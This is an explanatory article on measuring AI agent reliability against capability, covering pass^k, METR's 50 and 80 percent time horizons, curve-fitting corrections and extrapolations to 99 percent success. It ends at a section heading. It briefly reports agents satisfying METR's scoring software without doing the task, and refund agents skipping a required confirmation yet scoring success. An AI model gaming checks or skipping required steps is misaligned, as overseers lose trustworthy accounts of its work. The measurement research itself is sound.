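# Whether AI agent reliability improves as fast as AI agent capability

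## What capability and reliability mean for an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps through tools such as a terminal, a browser or a database. The model reads a request, picks a tool, reads the result and repeats this until it stops. Software called a harness supplies the tools, the memory and this loop. AI agents complete longer and harder tasks each year. Whether they also fail less often, more predictably and less harmfully depends on which measure of reliability is used, and on whether the tasks stay fixed or get longer and harder as agents improve.

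An agent that processes refunds for an online shop might get a message from a customer who wants to return a water bottle. The agent looks up her order, checks the returns policy, asks her to confirm and changes the order's status to "return requested". This is one task. Each run through it is an attempt, and the success rate is the share of attempts that end well. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark (a set of test tasks with a scoring rule) from customer-service work like this, with a second language model playing the customer. Their scoring software compares the shop's database at the end of the conversation with the one correct end state, and checks that the agent's replies contain the information the customer needed. This is quick and doesn't depend on a grader's judgment. But Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can break the policy by issuing the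 right refund without first asking the customer to confirm, and still score a success.

### Two agents with the same success rate

Suppose that two AI agents that handle refunds each succeed on 80 percent of attempts, so a ranking by average score would place them equal. One, the fixed-fault agent, handles the same 80 percent of tasks correctly every time and fails the rest every time, perhaps because it misapplies the rule for orders paid with gift cards. The other, the random-fault agent, has an 80 percent chance of success on every task.

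An AI agent can fail at random because a language model usually produces each word by a weighted random draw, so two runs on the same request can diverge early and end differently. Turning off the random draw does not quite eliminate this variation. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points to small numerical differences that remain, for instance when the load on a server changes how it groups its calculations.

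Capability is what an agent can do at least some of the time. Reliability is how dependably it does what it can do, including how predictably and how harmfully it fails. By these definitions, the random-fault agent is more capable, because it can process any refund on a good run. The fixed-fault agent can do less but is more dependable at what it can do. The shop can send every gift-card order to a member of staff, and the agent will handle the rest without failures. The shop can't do this with the random-fault agent, because nothing about an order shows whether the agent will fail. The fixed-fault agent has this advantage only once someone finds out which fifth of the tasks fails. Until then, customers with gift cards get no refund, however often they try.

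Two measures put numbers on the difference. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k attempts succeed. Both are averages over the tasks in a test set. With three attempts, the fixed-fault agent scores 80 percent on both measures, because repeating a task never changes its outcome. For the random-fault agent, the chance of three failures in a row is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent, which makes pass@3 99.2 percent. The chance of three successes in a row is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, so pass^3 is 51.2 percent. More attempts drive the two figures further apart:

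| Measure | Fixed-fault agent | Random-fault agent |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 80% | 80% |
| pass@3 | 80% | 99.2% |
| pass^3 | 80% | 51.2% |
| pass@8 | 80% | over 99.99% |
| pass^8 | 80% | 16.8% |

A real agent's pass^k falls between two extremes. If the agent has an average success rate of p and its attempts don't influence one another, pass^k can range from p^k, if it is equally likely to succeed at every task, to p, if it always succeeds at some tasks and always fails at the rest.

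Pass@k came first, from programming. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) adopted it from earlier work and gave it the form now in general use. They note that it is equivalent to scoring the best of k samples, as chosen by an oracle that already knows the tests. This is reasonable for code, since a programmer can often run ten candidate programs through a set of tests and keep one that passes. A refund desk has no such oracle, and by the time anyone notices a wrong refund, the money has gone. Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k for work of this sort, where thousands of customers bring the same request and each gets one attempt.

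If an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the unbiased estimate of pass^k for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This is the share of all possible groups of k attempts in which every attempt succeeded. The corresponding estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k). If an agent succeeds in four attempts out of five, its estimated pass^3 is 4/10, or 40 percent. Cubing the observed 80 percent success rate would give 51.2 percent, but that method overestimates pass^3 on average because a success count above the expected number raises the cube by more than an equally large shortfall lowers it.

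The attempts also have to be separate runs. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises counting the test cases that check a single program as separate attempts. Ten checks on one refund can show whether the agent handled that refund correctly, but not whether it would do so again on another run.

### Failures that differ in kind

Pass^k captures only part of reliability. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) points out that it covers consistency, meaning how similar an agent's outcomes and behaviour are when it repeats the same task, but not how the agent handles reworded requests or faulty tools. A refund agent might process "cancel my order" perfectly every time but mishandle "I don't want this any more". It might also be confidently wrong when expressing doubt would have led a colleague to step in. In *New Paper*, a post for general readers, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish accuracy, which concerns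 how often an agent fails, from reliability, which concerns the nature of those failures. The Princeton group's twelve measures of agent reliability follow from that distinction.

An agent that never fails is also perfectly consistent, and it can be certain of success without ever being wrong, so measuring its reliability separately would be redundant. Rabanser and colleagues accept this at a success rate of 100 percent but reject it at any lower rate. At an average success rate of 99.9 percent, pass^3, the chance of succeeding on all three attempts, is at least 99.7 percent, so it hardly matters over three attempts whether faults are fixed or random. It matters much more over a thousand refunds, because an agent with a 99.9 percent chance on each gets through all of them without a failure only about 37 percent of the time. Rabanser and colleagues judge, without having measured it, that reliability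 stops being an issue for unsupervised, high-stakes work at a level between 99.9 and 99.999 percent.

An average also leaves out how much harm each failure does. Most of the refund agent's failures do little harm, such as sending a customer the wrong form or refusing a valid return that a manager later approves. Once in many thousands of runs, it might refund $54,000 instead of $54, or wipe the order records. A rare failure with severe consequences is called a tail failure, and a success rate gives it the same weight as sending the wrong form.

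Aviation and nuclear engineering deal with this by setting tolerable failure rates that depend on the consequences of failure. If 99.9 percent of an airline's flights pass without a fault, that is a fine record when the faults are broken reading lights but a disastrous one when they are crashes. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), sorts failures of aircraft systems by severity. A minor failure may occur about once in 1,000 flight hours, a major one about once in 100,000, a hazardous one about once in 10 million, and a catastrophic one no more than about once in a billion. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the last figure comes from a target of less than one fatal accident from system failures per 10 million hours. A large aircraft has about 100 separate ways to fail catastrophically, so each is allowed a hundredth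 of that rate.

Reactor safety followed a similar course. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2025, traces the idea to a 1967 British proposal that tied the acceptable frequency of an accident to its consequences. In 1983 the commission adopted, for a trial period, the objective that the chance of a large-scale core melt should be less than one in 10,000 per year of a reactor's operation. Its 1986 policy left that number out and proposed a guideline for a worse event, that a large release of radioactive material should have a frequency below one in 1,000,000 per year.

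AI agents do not yet have anything equivalent. Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system performs its intended function without failure, for a given period and under given conditions, and this definition does not carry over easily to agents. Rabanser and colleagues argue that its main terms are unsettled for them. A correct refund that skipped the identity check may or may not count as a failure. The conditions are also hard to specify, because nobody can list in advance what customers will ask, and the shop's software changes from month to month.

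### The time horizon

Success rates are also a weak measure of progress because they depend on how hard the test is. Scoring 80 percent on disputed orders is harder than scoring 80 percent on simple returns. The time horizon addresses this by using human working time as a common scale of difficulty. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, times skilled people on a range of tasks, runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve to its success rate as the tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses "time horizon at p percent" to mean the task length, in skilled-human working time, at which the curve gives the agent a p percent chance of success. An agent with a 50 percent horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

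The two hours describe the task. They do not describe how long the agent runs, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Nor does repetition add up to length. A thousand five-minute refunds are a five-minute task done a thousand times, and an agent that works through them all night has shown a horizon of five minutes. A two-hour task for the refund agent would be something like untangling an order that the shop split across several deliveries, charged twice and partly refunded already, where each discovery changes what to check next. (METR's own tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so refunds serve here only as an illustration.)

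A time horizon does not show whether an agent fails the same tasks every time or fails at random. According to METR, a two-hour horizon means something between being able to do half of all two-hour tasks and having a 50% chance of success on each one.

### Three readings of "as fast"

The claim that reliability improves as fast as capability can mean at least three things.

The doubling time is how long the best time horizon takes to double. On the doubling-time reading, reliability keeps pace with capability if the 50 percent and 80 percent horizons double over the same period, so the ratio between them stays constant. METR uses this sense when it expects horizons at higher success levels to follow a trend like those at 50 and 80 percent. A refund agent passes this test if its 50 percent horizon grows from two hours to four while its 80 percent horizon grows from 20 minutes to 40, although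 the 80 percent horizon is still only a sixth of the 50 percent horizon.

Under the fixed-task reading, reliability improves if the agent fails less often on the same tasks, regardless of its time horizon. The shop might give each new version of the agent the same 1,000 refund requests and count the failures. The rate of improvement depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. A drop from 10 percent to 1 percent is nine percentage points and a drop from 1 percent to 0.1 percent is less than one, but both are tenfold cuts. Rabanser and colleagues expect each tenfold cut to be about as hard as the one before. However, they call a falling failure rate a gain in accuracy, and count reliability as improved only if the remaining failures have become more consistent, easier to foresee or less severe. Some of the disagreement over whether reliability lags behind capability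 comes from this difference in definitions.

Under the accident reading, the question is whether agents in use cause fewer or milder accidents. The answer depends on how often the agents fail, how much work people give them, and how much damage people leave them able to do.

The two readings can give different answers. Both of the refund agent's horizons could double in a year while it kept misreading one clause of the returns policy, so that it failed 3 percent of simple five-minute refunds before and after. Reliability would then have kept pace with capability on the doubling-time reading, but would not have improved on the fixed-task reading. Or the 50 percent horizon could grow from two hours to eight while the 80 percent horizon only doubled and failures on the shop's list fell from 8 percent to 5. Reliability would then lag behind capability on the doubling-time reading, even though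 it had improved on the fixed-task reading.

A lower failure rate does not guarantee fewer accidents either. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 refunds a day, gets 10 percent wrong and loses $20 on each mistake, for a daily loss of $2,000. The next version gets only 5 percent wrong, so the shop gives it 4,000 refunds a day and lets it handle more expensive goods, which raises the average loss per mistake to $50. The agent now makes 200 mistakes a day instead of 100, and the daily loss grows to $10,000. Conversely, if the shop keeps the old version but requires a supervisor to approve any refund above $500, its worst losses shrink even though the agent fails just as often.

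## METR's time horizons at 50 and 80 percent success

METR reports time horizons at both 50 and 80 percent success, so its records are the main evidence on whether reliability and capability double at the same rate. From 2019 to 2025 the two horizons doubled at almost the same rate, with the 80 percent horizon about a fifth as long as the 50 percent one. The gap appeared to widen in early 2026, but much of the widening disappears under other reasonable ways of analysing the same test runs.

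### How METR measures a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks that take from one second to 30 hours of work. One of the shortest is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, with only examples to show the rules. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing financial trades run 30 times faster.

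Skilled professionals with an average of about five years' experience made timed attempts at most of these tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which is less sensitive to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average is. For 21 tasks, researchers estimated the length instead.

The professionals succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts (51 percent) on the two sets that contain the longer tasks. A task's length is therefore the time it takes someone who manages to finish it, and an agent that succeeds 80 percent of the time is being compared with people who also fail. The professionals were also new to each task, so an hour on METR's scale is an hour of work for a competent newcomer. When Kwa and colleagues tried the method on METR's own code fixes, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, and the agents' success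 rates were consistent with the contractors' times.

The agents then attempt the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times on each task, and METR now launches six runs. Software scores every run as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, such as a program's speed, the agent succeeds if it reaches a threshold that represents human performance. METR also looks for runs in which an agent satisfied the scoring software without doing the task, and human reviewers decide whether to change those scores.

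Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results. This S-shaped curve shows the success rate falling from near 100 percent on the shortest tasks towards zero on the longest. Task length is on a logarithmic axis, so the step from one minute to two is as wide as the step from one hour to two. The curve's two parameters are the task length at which it crosses 50 percent and how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR picks the values that make the observed successes and failures most likely, giving less weight to each task from a large family of similar ones. It reads the 80 percent horizon off the same curve and runs no separate tests for it.

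### Why the slope decides the question

Let t be the length of a task, h₅₀ an agent's 50 percent horizon and β the slope per doubling of task length. The curve gives the success rate p through the equation

logit(p) = β × (log₂ h₅₀ − log₂ t)

where logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), the odds of success. At 50 percent the odds are even and the logit is zero. Every doubling of task length lowers the logit by β. The horizon at p percent, h_p, is the length t that solves this equation for a chosen p:

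h_p = h₅₀ × 2^(−logit(p)/β)

(METR measures length in natural logarithms instead of doublings. This makes its β about 1.44 times as large but leaves the horizons the same.)

At 80 percent success, the odds are 4 to 1 and the logit is 1.39. If β is 0.6, the 80 percent horizon is h₅₀ × 2^(−2.31), or a fifth of the 50 percent horizon. An agent with this slope and a 50 percent horizon of two hours should succeed on 35 percent of four-hour tasks, 65 percent of one-hour tasks, 77 percent of half-hour tasks and 80 percent of 24-minute tasks.

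The ratio of the two horizons, h₅₀ / h₈₀ = 2^(1.39/β), depends only on the slope β. If successive models have longer horizons but the same slope, the ratio stays constant and both horizons double in the same time. The horizons at 90 or 99 percent then double in that time too, if the curve still describes agents correctly at those levels, which is disputed. If the slope gets steeper from model to model, the 80 percent horizon grows faster than the 50 percent horizon, and if the slope gets flatter, it grows more slowly.

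If the slope stayed constant, reliability would also improve when measured on fixed tasks. With β at 0.6, each doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds of failure on a task of any given length by about 0.55. When failures are already rare, that nearly halves the failure rate, so a tenfold cut takes almost four doublings. That would take a little over two years if the horizon doubles every seven months, or about 15 months if it doubles every four. These figures hold only where the logistic curve fits the data, and it fits poorly on very easy tasks.

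### Nearly equal doubling times up to 2025

Kwa and colleagues applied the method to 12 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019, which had a 50 percent horizon of two seconds, to OpenAI's o3 in 2025, which had one of 110 minutes. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons and got a doubling time of 207 days at 50 percent success (95 percent confidence interval 166 to 240 days) and 204 days at 80 percent. They treat the three-day difference as within the margin of error. Over six years, it would lengthen the 80 percent horizon by only about a tenth more than the 50 percent horizon.

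The 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50 percent horizons, which corresponds to a β between about 0.5 and 0.7. Kwa and colleagues conclude that models that sometimes succeed on difficult tasks still can't reliably complete tasks of moderate length. They are more confident in the growth rate than in any one model's horizon, because tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty for AI models. Too many easy tasks in the test set would lengthen every model's horizon but leave the trend much the same.

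Some of the growth in the 50 percent horizon may come from agents working more reliably within a run. A long task consists of many steps, and an agent that notices a mistake and recovers will get further. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, an early reasoning model (a model trained to produce a long chain of intermediate text before it answers or acts). GPT-4 failed 12 times by repeating an action that hadn't worked, and o1 only twice, but o1 gave up too early in 16 runs, compared with 8 for GPT-4. The comparison is loose because o1 completed more tasks, so its failures came from harder ones. Still, it suggests that capability on long tasks and reliability on short steps are partly the same thing, which might be why the two doubling times agree.

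METR's best-known critics object more to the level of the horizons and to the tasks than to the equal growth rates. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus argues that a graph requiring only 50 percent success does not address reliable performance at all, and says the 80 percent version has the same general shape at a much lower level. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, also finds the rate of improvement similar at the two levels. Marcus is right that a 50 percent horizon can't show whether an agent is fit to work alone. The 80 percent series partly addresses his objection as it applies to the rate of progress, but it covers only one other success level. Kwa and colleagues say they had too few tasks to measure a 95 percent horizon with confidence.

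Witkin's objection to the tasks matters more for reliability. He quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work, including that very few are "punishing". The success rates therefore give little information about work in which a single mistake can't be undone.

One figure from METR helps separate fixed faults from random ones. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the first test set. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The share of tasks on which all runs succeeded estimates pass^k, where k is the number of runs. If GPT-5 had had an even chance on every task, that share would have been under 2 percent with six runs. So most of its failures at this length came from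 particular tasks it couldn't do, as with the fixed-fault refund agent.

### A wider gap in early 2026

tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, relayed METR's figures for o3 and GPT-5 at both success levels. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, a later analysis by METR gives a 50 percent horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. The analysis also gives an 80 percent horizon of 1 hour 16 minutes after an upward adjustment of 9 percent, which implies about 1 hour 10 minutes before it. The ratios and slopes in the table follow from these values.

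| Model | Task suite and curve fit | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | β per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | First suite, before the March 2026 correction | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5 | First suite, before the March 2026 correction | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Suite 1.1, after the correction | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 10.3 | 0.41 |

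At face value, METR's estimates show the 50 percent horizon growing about fivefold between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, while the 80 percent horizon grew less than threefold. Reliability would then be lagging capability when judged by doubling times. It would still have improved on tasks of a fixed length, since the formula gives a failure rate on 15-minute tasks of about 14 percent for GPT-5 and about 9 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

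Three models are too few to show a trend, and the last row is not directly comparable with the others. In January 2026 METR (2026) adopted a second version of its test set, suite 1.1, which has about 230 tasks, and new software for running the tests. To check the long-run trend, METR combined the new estimates with the old ones for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and got a doubling time of 196 days, the same as on the old suite. Estimates for individual models changed more. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reads GPT-5's 50 percent horizon off METR's later chart as three hours, about a third longer than the original figure.

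METR also corrected a mistake in its curve fitting on 3 March 2026. The fitting procedure had included a penalty on the square of β. Statisticians use such penalties to reduce overfitting, but this one pulled every slope towards zero and made the curves flatter than the data warranted, which widened the gap between the 50 and 80 percent horizons. Removing the penalty cut the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. It generally raised the 80 percent horizons, and the effect was larger for earlier models.

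The correction strengthens the evidence that the ratios in the table are growing. METR published the figures for o3 and GPT-5 while the penalty was in place, so their true ratios were probably somewhat lower than 4.6 and 5.5. The ratio for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from the corrected fit and is still above 10.

### How much of the gap comes from the analysis

METR refitted its data in several other ways in March 2026, mainly to see how much the 50 percent horizons would change. The results also show that the ratio is sensitive to how the data are fitted.

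Agents occasionally fail very easy tasks, which is one source of error in the horizons. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on a task that takes a person a few seconds, so even a handful of failures there makes the fitted curve flatter. The suite contains no tasks longer than 30 hours, so there are few failures on long tasks to pull the curve down, and it crosses 50 percent at too long a task length. METR tested this by changing Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every run of every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this makes the agent strictly better, its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80 percent horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. The ratio between the two horizons dropped from about 10 to about 4.5.

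Those failures on easy tasks distort the estimate of the 50 percent horizon, but they are useful evidence about reliability because they mean that some of an agent's failures have little to do with task length. METR cites research suggesting that people also fail between one in 200 and one in 100 trivial tasks. The ratio of two horizons is a poor measure of such failures, because a few failures on ten-second tasks shift the long end of the curve by hours.

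Errors in the task lengths also flatten the curve. METR estimates that 80 percent of single timed attempts by people fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80 percent of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. If METR records an hour-long task as taking 20 minutes, an agent that fails it will seem to have failed a short task, and the curve will bend down too early. Such errors lower the 80 percent horizon. Noise in the lengths also makes the longest tasks look longer than they are, which raises the 50 percent horizons of the strongest models.

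METR can't remove the noise, but it can add more and watch what happens. It drew random errors of the size already present, fitted the curve to 200 altered copies of the data at each level of extra noise, and extended the resulting trend backwards to estimate what noise-free data would give. It did this for several types of curve. The ratios here follow from METR's horizons for Claude Opus 4.6:

| Curve | Ratio before adjustment | 50% horizon after | 80% horizon after | Ratio after |
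|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, with the model's own slope | 10.3 | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min | 6.0 |
| Logistic, with success capped at 99.5% | 8.8 | 7 h 4 min | 1 h 25 min | 5.0 |
| Logistic, with one slope for all models | 5.2 | 7 h 51 min | 1 h 30 min | 5.2 |
| Weibull survival curve | 9.9 | 6 h 49 min | 1 h 14 min | 5.5 |

The Weibull curve models failure at a task the way a medical study models death. After the adjustment, all four ratios lie between 5 and 6, within the range that Kwa and colleagues reported for models up to 2025. But the same adjustment would also lower the ratios of earlier models. METR roughly guesses that 80 percent horizons should rise by about 20 percent, which would lower GPT-5's ratio from 5.5 to about 4.6. The gap between the 50 and 80 percent horizons may therefore still have widened modestly. The method is also very imprecise. METR can't rule out that the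 leading models' 50 percent horizons need no adjustment, or that they should be cut by 60 percent.

The most direct evidence on whether slopes differ is a prediction test by METR. For each model and each family of similar tasks, METR fitted a curve without that family and used it to predict the model's results on those tasks. Predictions had less error, on both of METR's measures, when all models shared one slope than when each had its own. METR had first tried moving each model's slope part of the way towards the average, and predictions kept improving the further it moved them.

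If all models share a common slope, the ratio between the two horizons is 5.2 for every model, so the horizons necessarily grow at the same rate. The prediction test shows that with about 230 tasks, an estimate of one model's slope contains more noise than information, but it doesn't prove that the slopes are equal. A real change in slope as large as the one in the first table could go undetected, in either direction.

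Claude Opus 4.6 should fail about 9 percent of 15-minute tasks on its own slope and about 5 percent on the common slope, a difference large enough to matter in practice. Counting failures on a large set of 15-minute tasks would be a better way to find out which figure is right than looking at the horizons.

A few tasks can also move both horizons a long way. The first suite and suite 1.1 each include a small group of machine-learning research tasks, five of which are public in suite 1.1. Claude Opus 4.6 did much better on them than its predecessor, rising from zero to 100 percent on one. When METR left out all the public tasks, the model's 50 percent horizon dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them, and METR suspects the drop simply shows how much a small number of tasks can matter. Lee quotes METR's David Rein as saying,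 "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," and reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for the model's 50 percent horizon.

### Longer tasks and judgement

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called suite 1.1 nearly saturated, meaning that the strongest models were close to the limit of what it could measure. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Marcus replied that the suite was too easy only at the 50 percent level, and that it still left plenty of room for improvement at 80 or 95 percent.

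He has a point, since Claude Opus 4.6's 80 percent horizon of a little over an hour is well within the range of task lengths. But the 80 percent horizon comes from a curve fitted to all the tasks, so problems elsewhere on the curve can still affect it. The choice of curve also has a larger relative effect on the 80 percent horizon than on the 50 percent horizon. For recent models, METR's alternative fits raise the 80 percent horizon by up to 100 percent and lower the 50 percent horizon by up to 35 percent.

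METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update adds tasks that take people far longer than those in the original suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), relaying an account in The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. It puts the doubling time for task length at roughly 3.6 months, nearly twice as fast as the 207 days in the original paper. A shorter doubling time does not by itself mean that reliability is keeping up, because the 80 percent horizon speeds up equally only if the slope of the curve relating success to task length holds steady.

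The update also includes open-ended tasks that call for judgement, on which the models did worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and fell short of human performance. METR (2026) had already included a set of rated conceptual arguments among the five tasks in its September assessment of Claude Opus 5.5.

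Sayash Kapoor, one of the Princeton researchers who proposed the twelve measures of reliability, told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results. A task with a checkable answer is easier to train on, because the developer can automatically reward a model each time it succeeds. Agents may also do such tasks more reliably, since they can often run the tests themselves and correct their work before stopping. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues noticed that agents struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to look for information they hadn't been pointed to.

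METR also rated its longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working or whether resources are limited. Among tasks of equal length, models did worse on the messier ones, but success rates rose at a similar pace on messier and tidier tasks. This supports the view that time horizons grow at a similar rate on messier work, even if they are shorter. But all of these tasks were scored automatically, and even the messier ones were tidier than most jobs.

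Figures from inside AI companies test the same assumption on actual work. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October 2026. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the horizon on such work at 80 percent success is growing much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

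## Estimating horizons at 99 percent success and above

A business that wants an agent to process refunds unsupervised needs far more than 80 percent success, but METR publishes no horizon above that level. Researchers have to estimate one by extending a fitted curve to success rates that METR's tests can barely measure. For an agent with a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours, the estimated 99 percent horizon is about ten minutes, three and a half minutes or under two minutes, depending on which of three common curves they use. With each curve, the 99 percent horizon doubles as fast as the 50 percent horizon only if the curve keeps its shape as agents improve.

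### The half-life model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest of these curves. It gives an agent the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in the minutes a skilled person would need. If that rate is λ per minute, the chance of getting through t minutes without a failure is e^(−λt). This reaches one half when t is ln 2 / λ, which is the 50 percent horizon h₅₀, so the success rate is

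p = 2^(−t/h₅₀)

The 50 percent horizon is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive element. An agent with a half-life of 12 hours succeeds on 71 percent of six-hour tasks, half of 12-hour tasks and a quarter of 24-hour tasks. Ord reasons that a long task is a chain of subtasks, and an agent that fails one of them fails the whole task. To complete a 24-hour task, this agent has to get through two 12-hour stretches in a row, each with a 50 percent chance of success, so it succeeds 25 percent of the time.

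Solving the equation for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

h_p = h₅₀ × ln p / ln 0.5

The 80 percent horizon is 0.32 times the 50 percent horizon, the 99 percent horizon is 1/69 of it, and the 99.9 percent horizon is 1/693 of it. Each additional nine in the success rate divides the horizon by about ten.

Because these fractions are the same for every agent, all the horizons double together. Measured by doubling time, reliability therefore improves as fast as capability, but it stays years behind. The 99 percent horizon is 1/69 of the 50 percent horizon, a gap of 6.1 doublings. If horizons double every seven months, the 99 percent horizon reaches any given length about three and a half years after the 50 percent horizon does, and the 99.9 percent horizon reaches it after about five and a half years. If they double every four months, the delays are about two years and a little over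 three. Cutting failures on short fixed tasks tenfold takes 3.3 doublings, compared with almost four on the logistic curve.

### Three curves for the same agent

The slope of METR's logistic curve sets the ratio between the 50 and 80 percent horizons. For a typical model up to 2025, the 80 percent horizon was a fifth of the 50 percent horizon. The log-odds of success at 99 percent are 3.31 times those at 80 percent, so the curve puts such a model's 99 percent horizon at its 50 percent horizon divided by 5^3.31, or about 207. At 99.9 percent, the divisor is about 3,040.

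The Weibull curve instead adds an exponent κ to the half-life model:

p = 2^(−(t/h₅₀)^κ)

With κ at 1, this is the half-life model again. With κ at 0.70, the 80 percent horizon is a fifth of the 50 percent horizon, as on the logistic curve. For an agent with a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours, the three curves give:

| Success rate | Half-life | Logistic | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 h 52 min | 2 h 24 min | 2 h 24 min |
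| 90% | 1 h 49 min | 56 min | 50 min |
| 99% | 10 min | 3.5 min | 1.8 min |
| 99.9% | 62 s | 14 s | 4 s |

The observed ratios count against the half-life model, which predicts that every agent's 50 percent horizon will be 3.1 times its 80 percent horizon. Ord had one pair of figures to compare, 59 minutes and 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and judged the ratio of about 4 to be within the margin of error. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* lists ratios for 12 OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, that range from 3.5 to 6.8. If the half-life model were right, errors must have raised all 12. Noise in the task lengths does inflate these ratios, so the half-life model may be less wrong than they suggest, but METR's noise-adjusted ratios for Claude Opus 4.6 were still between 5 and 6.

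The ratios don't distinguish between the logistic and Weibull curves, because the two are constructed to agree at 50 and 80 percent. At 99 percent they differ by a factor of two. Uncertainty about the slope affects the 99 percent estimate even more. If Claude Opus 4.6's own ratio of about 10 is right, the logistic curve gives it a 99 percent horizon of 19 seconds instead of three and a half minutes.

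### Whether the risk of failure changes during a task

Ord noticed that the half-life model fits people worse than it fits agents. The people METR tested succeeded on about half of 90-minute tasks. With a 90-minute half-life, they would succeed on only 0.4 percent of 12-hour tasks, which are eight half-lives long, but they succeeded on more than 20 percent. Ord gives the prediction as 6.25 percent, which understates the gap. This may be because people are better at repairing earlier mistakes, or because the results combine people of different ability. Averaging success curves with different half-lives produces a curve that falls more slowly on long tasks than a single half-life predicts.

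The same could happen with tasks. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and ten hours on the rest. It will succeed on 72 percent of one-hour tasks and 25 percent of ten-hour tasks. A single half-life that matched the 72 percent figure would predict under 4 percent success on ten-hour tasks. The agent's risk of failure seems to fall as a task goes on, although it is constant within every task.

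Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that this problem is general. Later researchers had fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people, which persuaded Ord that an agent's risk of failure falls as a task goes on. Zhao proves that this doesn't follow, because any logistic curve on which the 80 percent horizon is at most a quarter of the 50 percent horizon could come from tasks that each have a constant risk, or from tasks on which the risk rises.

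Repeated runs provide the missing information. If an agent fails at a constant rate λ during a task of length t, the chance that two independent runs both succeed is e^(−λt) × e^(−λt), which equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task twice as long. The equivalent task is more than twice as long if the failure rate falls during a task, and less than twice as long if it rises.

When Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs, no model showed clear evidence of a falling risk. For the strongest models, the median equivalent task was only 1.3 times as long on METR's first suite and 1.4 times as long on suite 1.1, which points to a rising risk. The evidence is stronger on the first suite, where the 95 percent intervals for all five of the strongest models excluded a factor of two, even when Zhao compared only runs launched at different times. On suite 1.1, the intervals for nine of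 ten models excluded a factor of two across all tasks, but none did when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed completing.

Even a clear result could mean either that the agent's risk of failure rises as it works or that tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people. METR never observes one task at several lengths, so its data can't separate these explanations.

### Errors that compound from step to step

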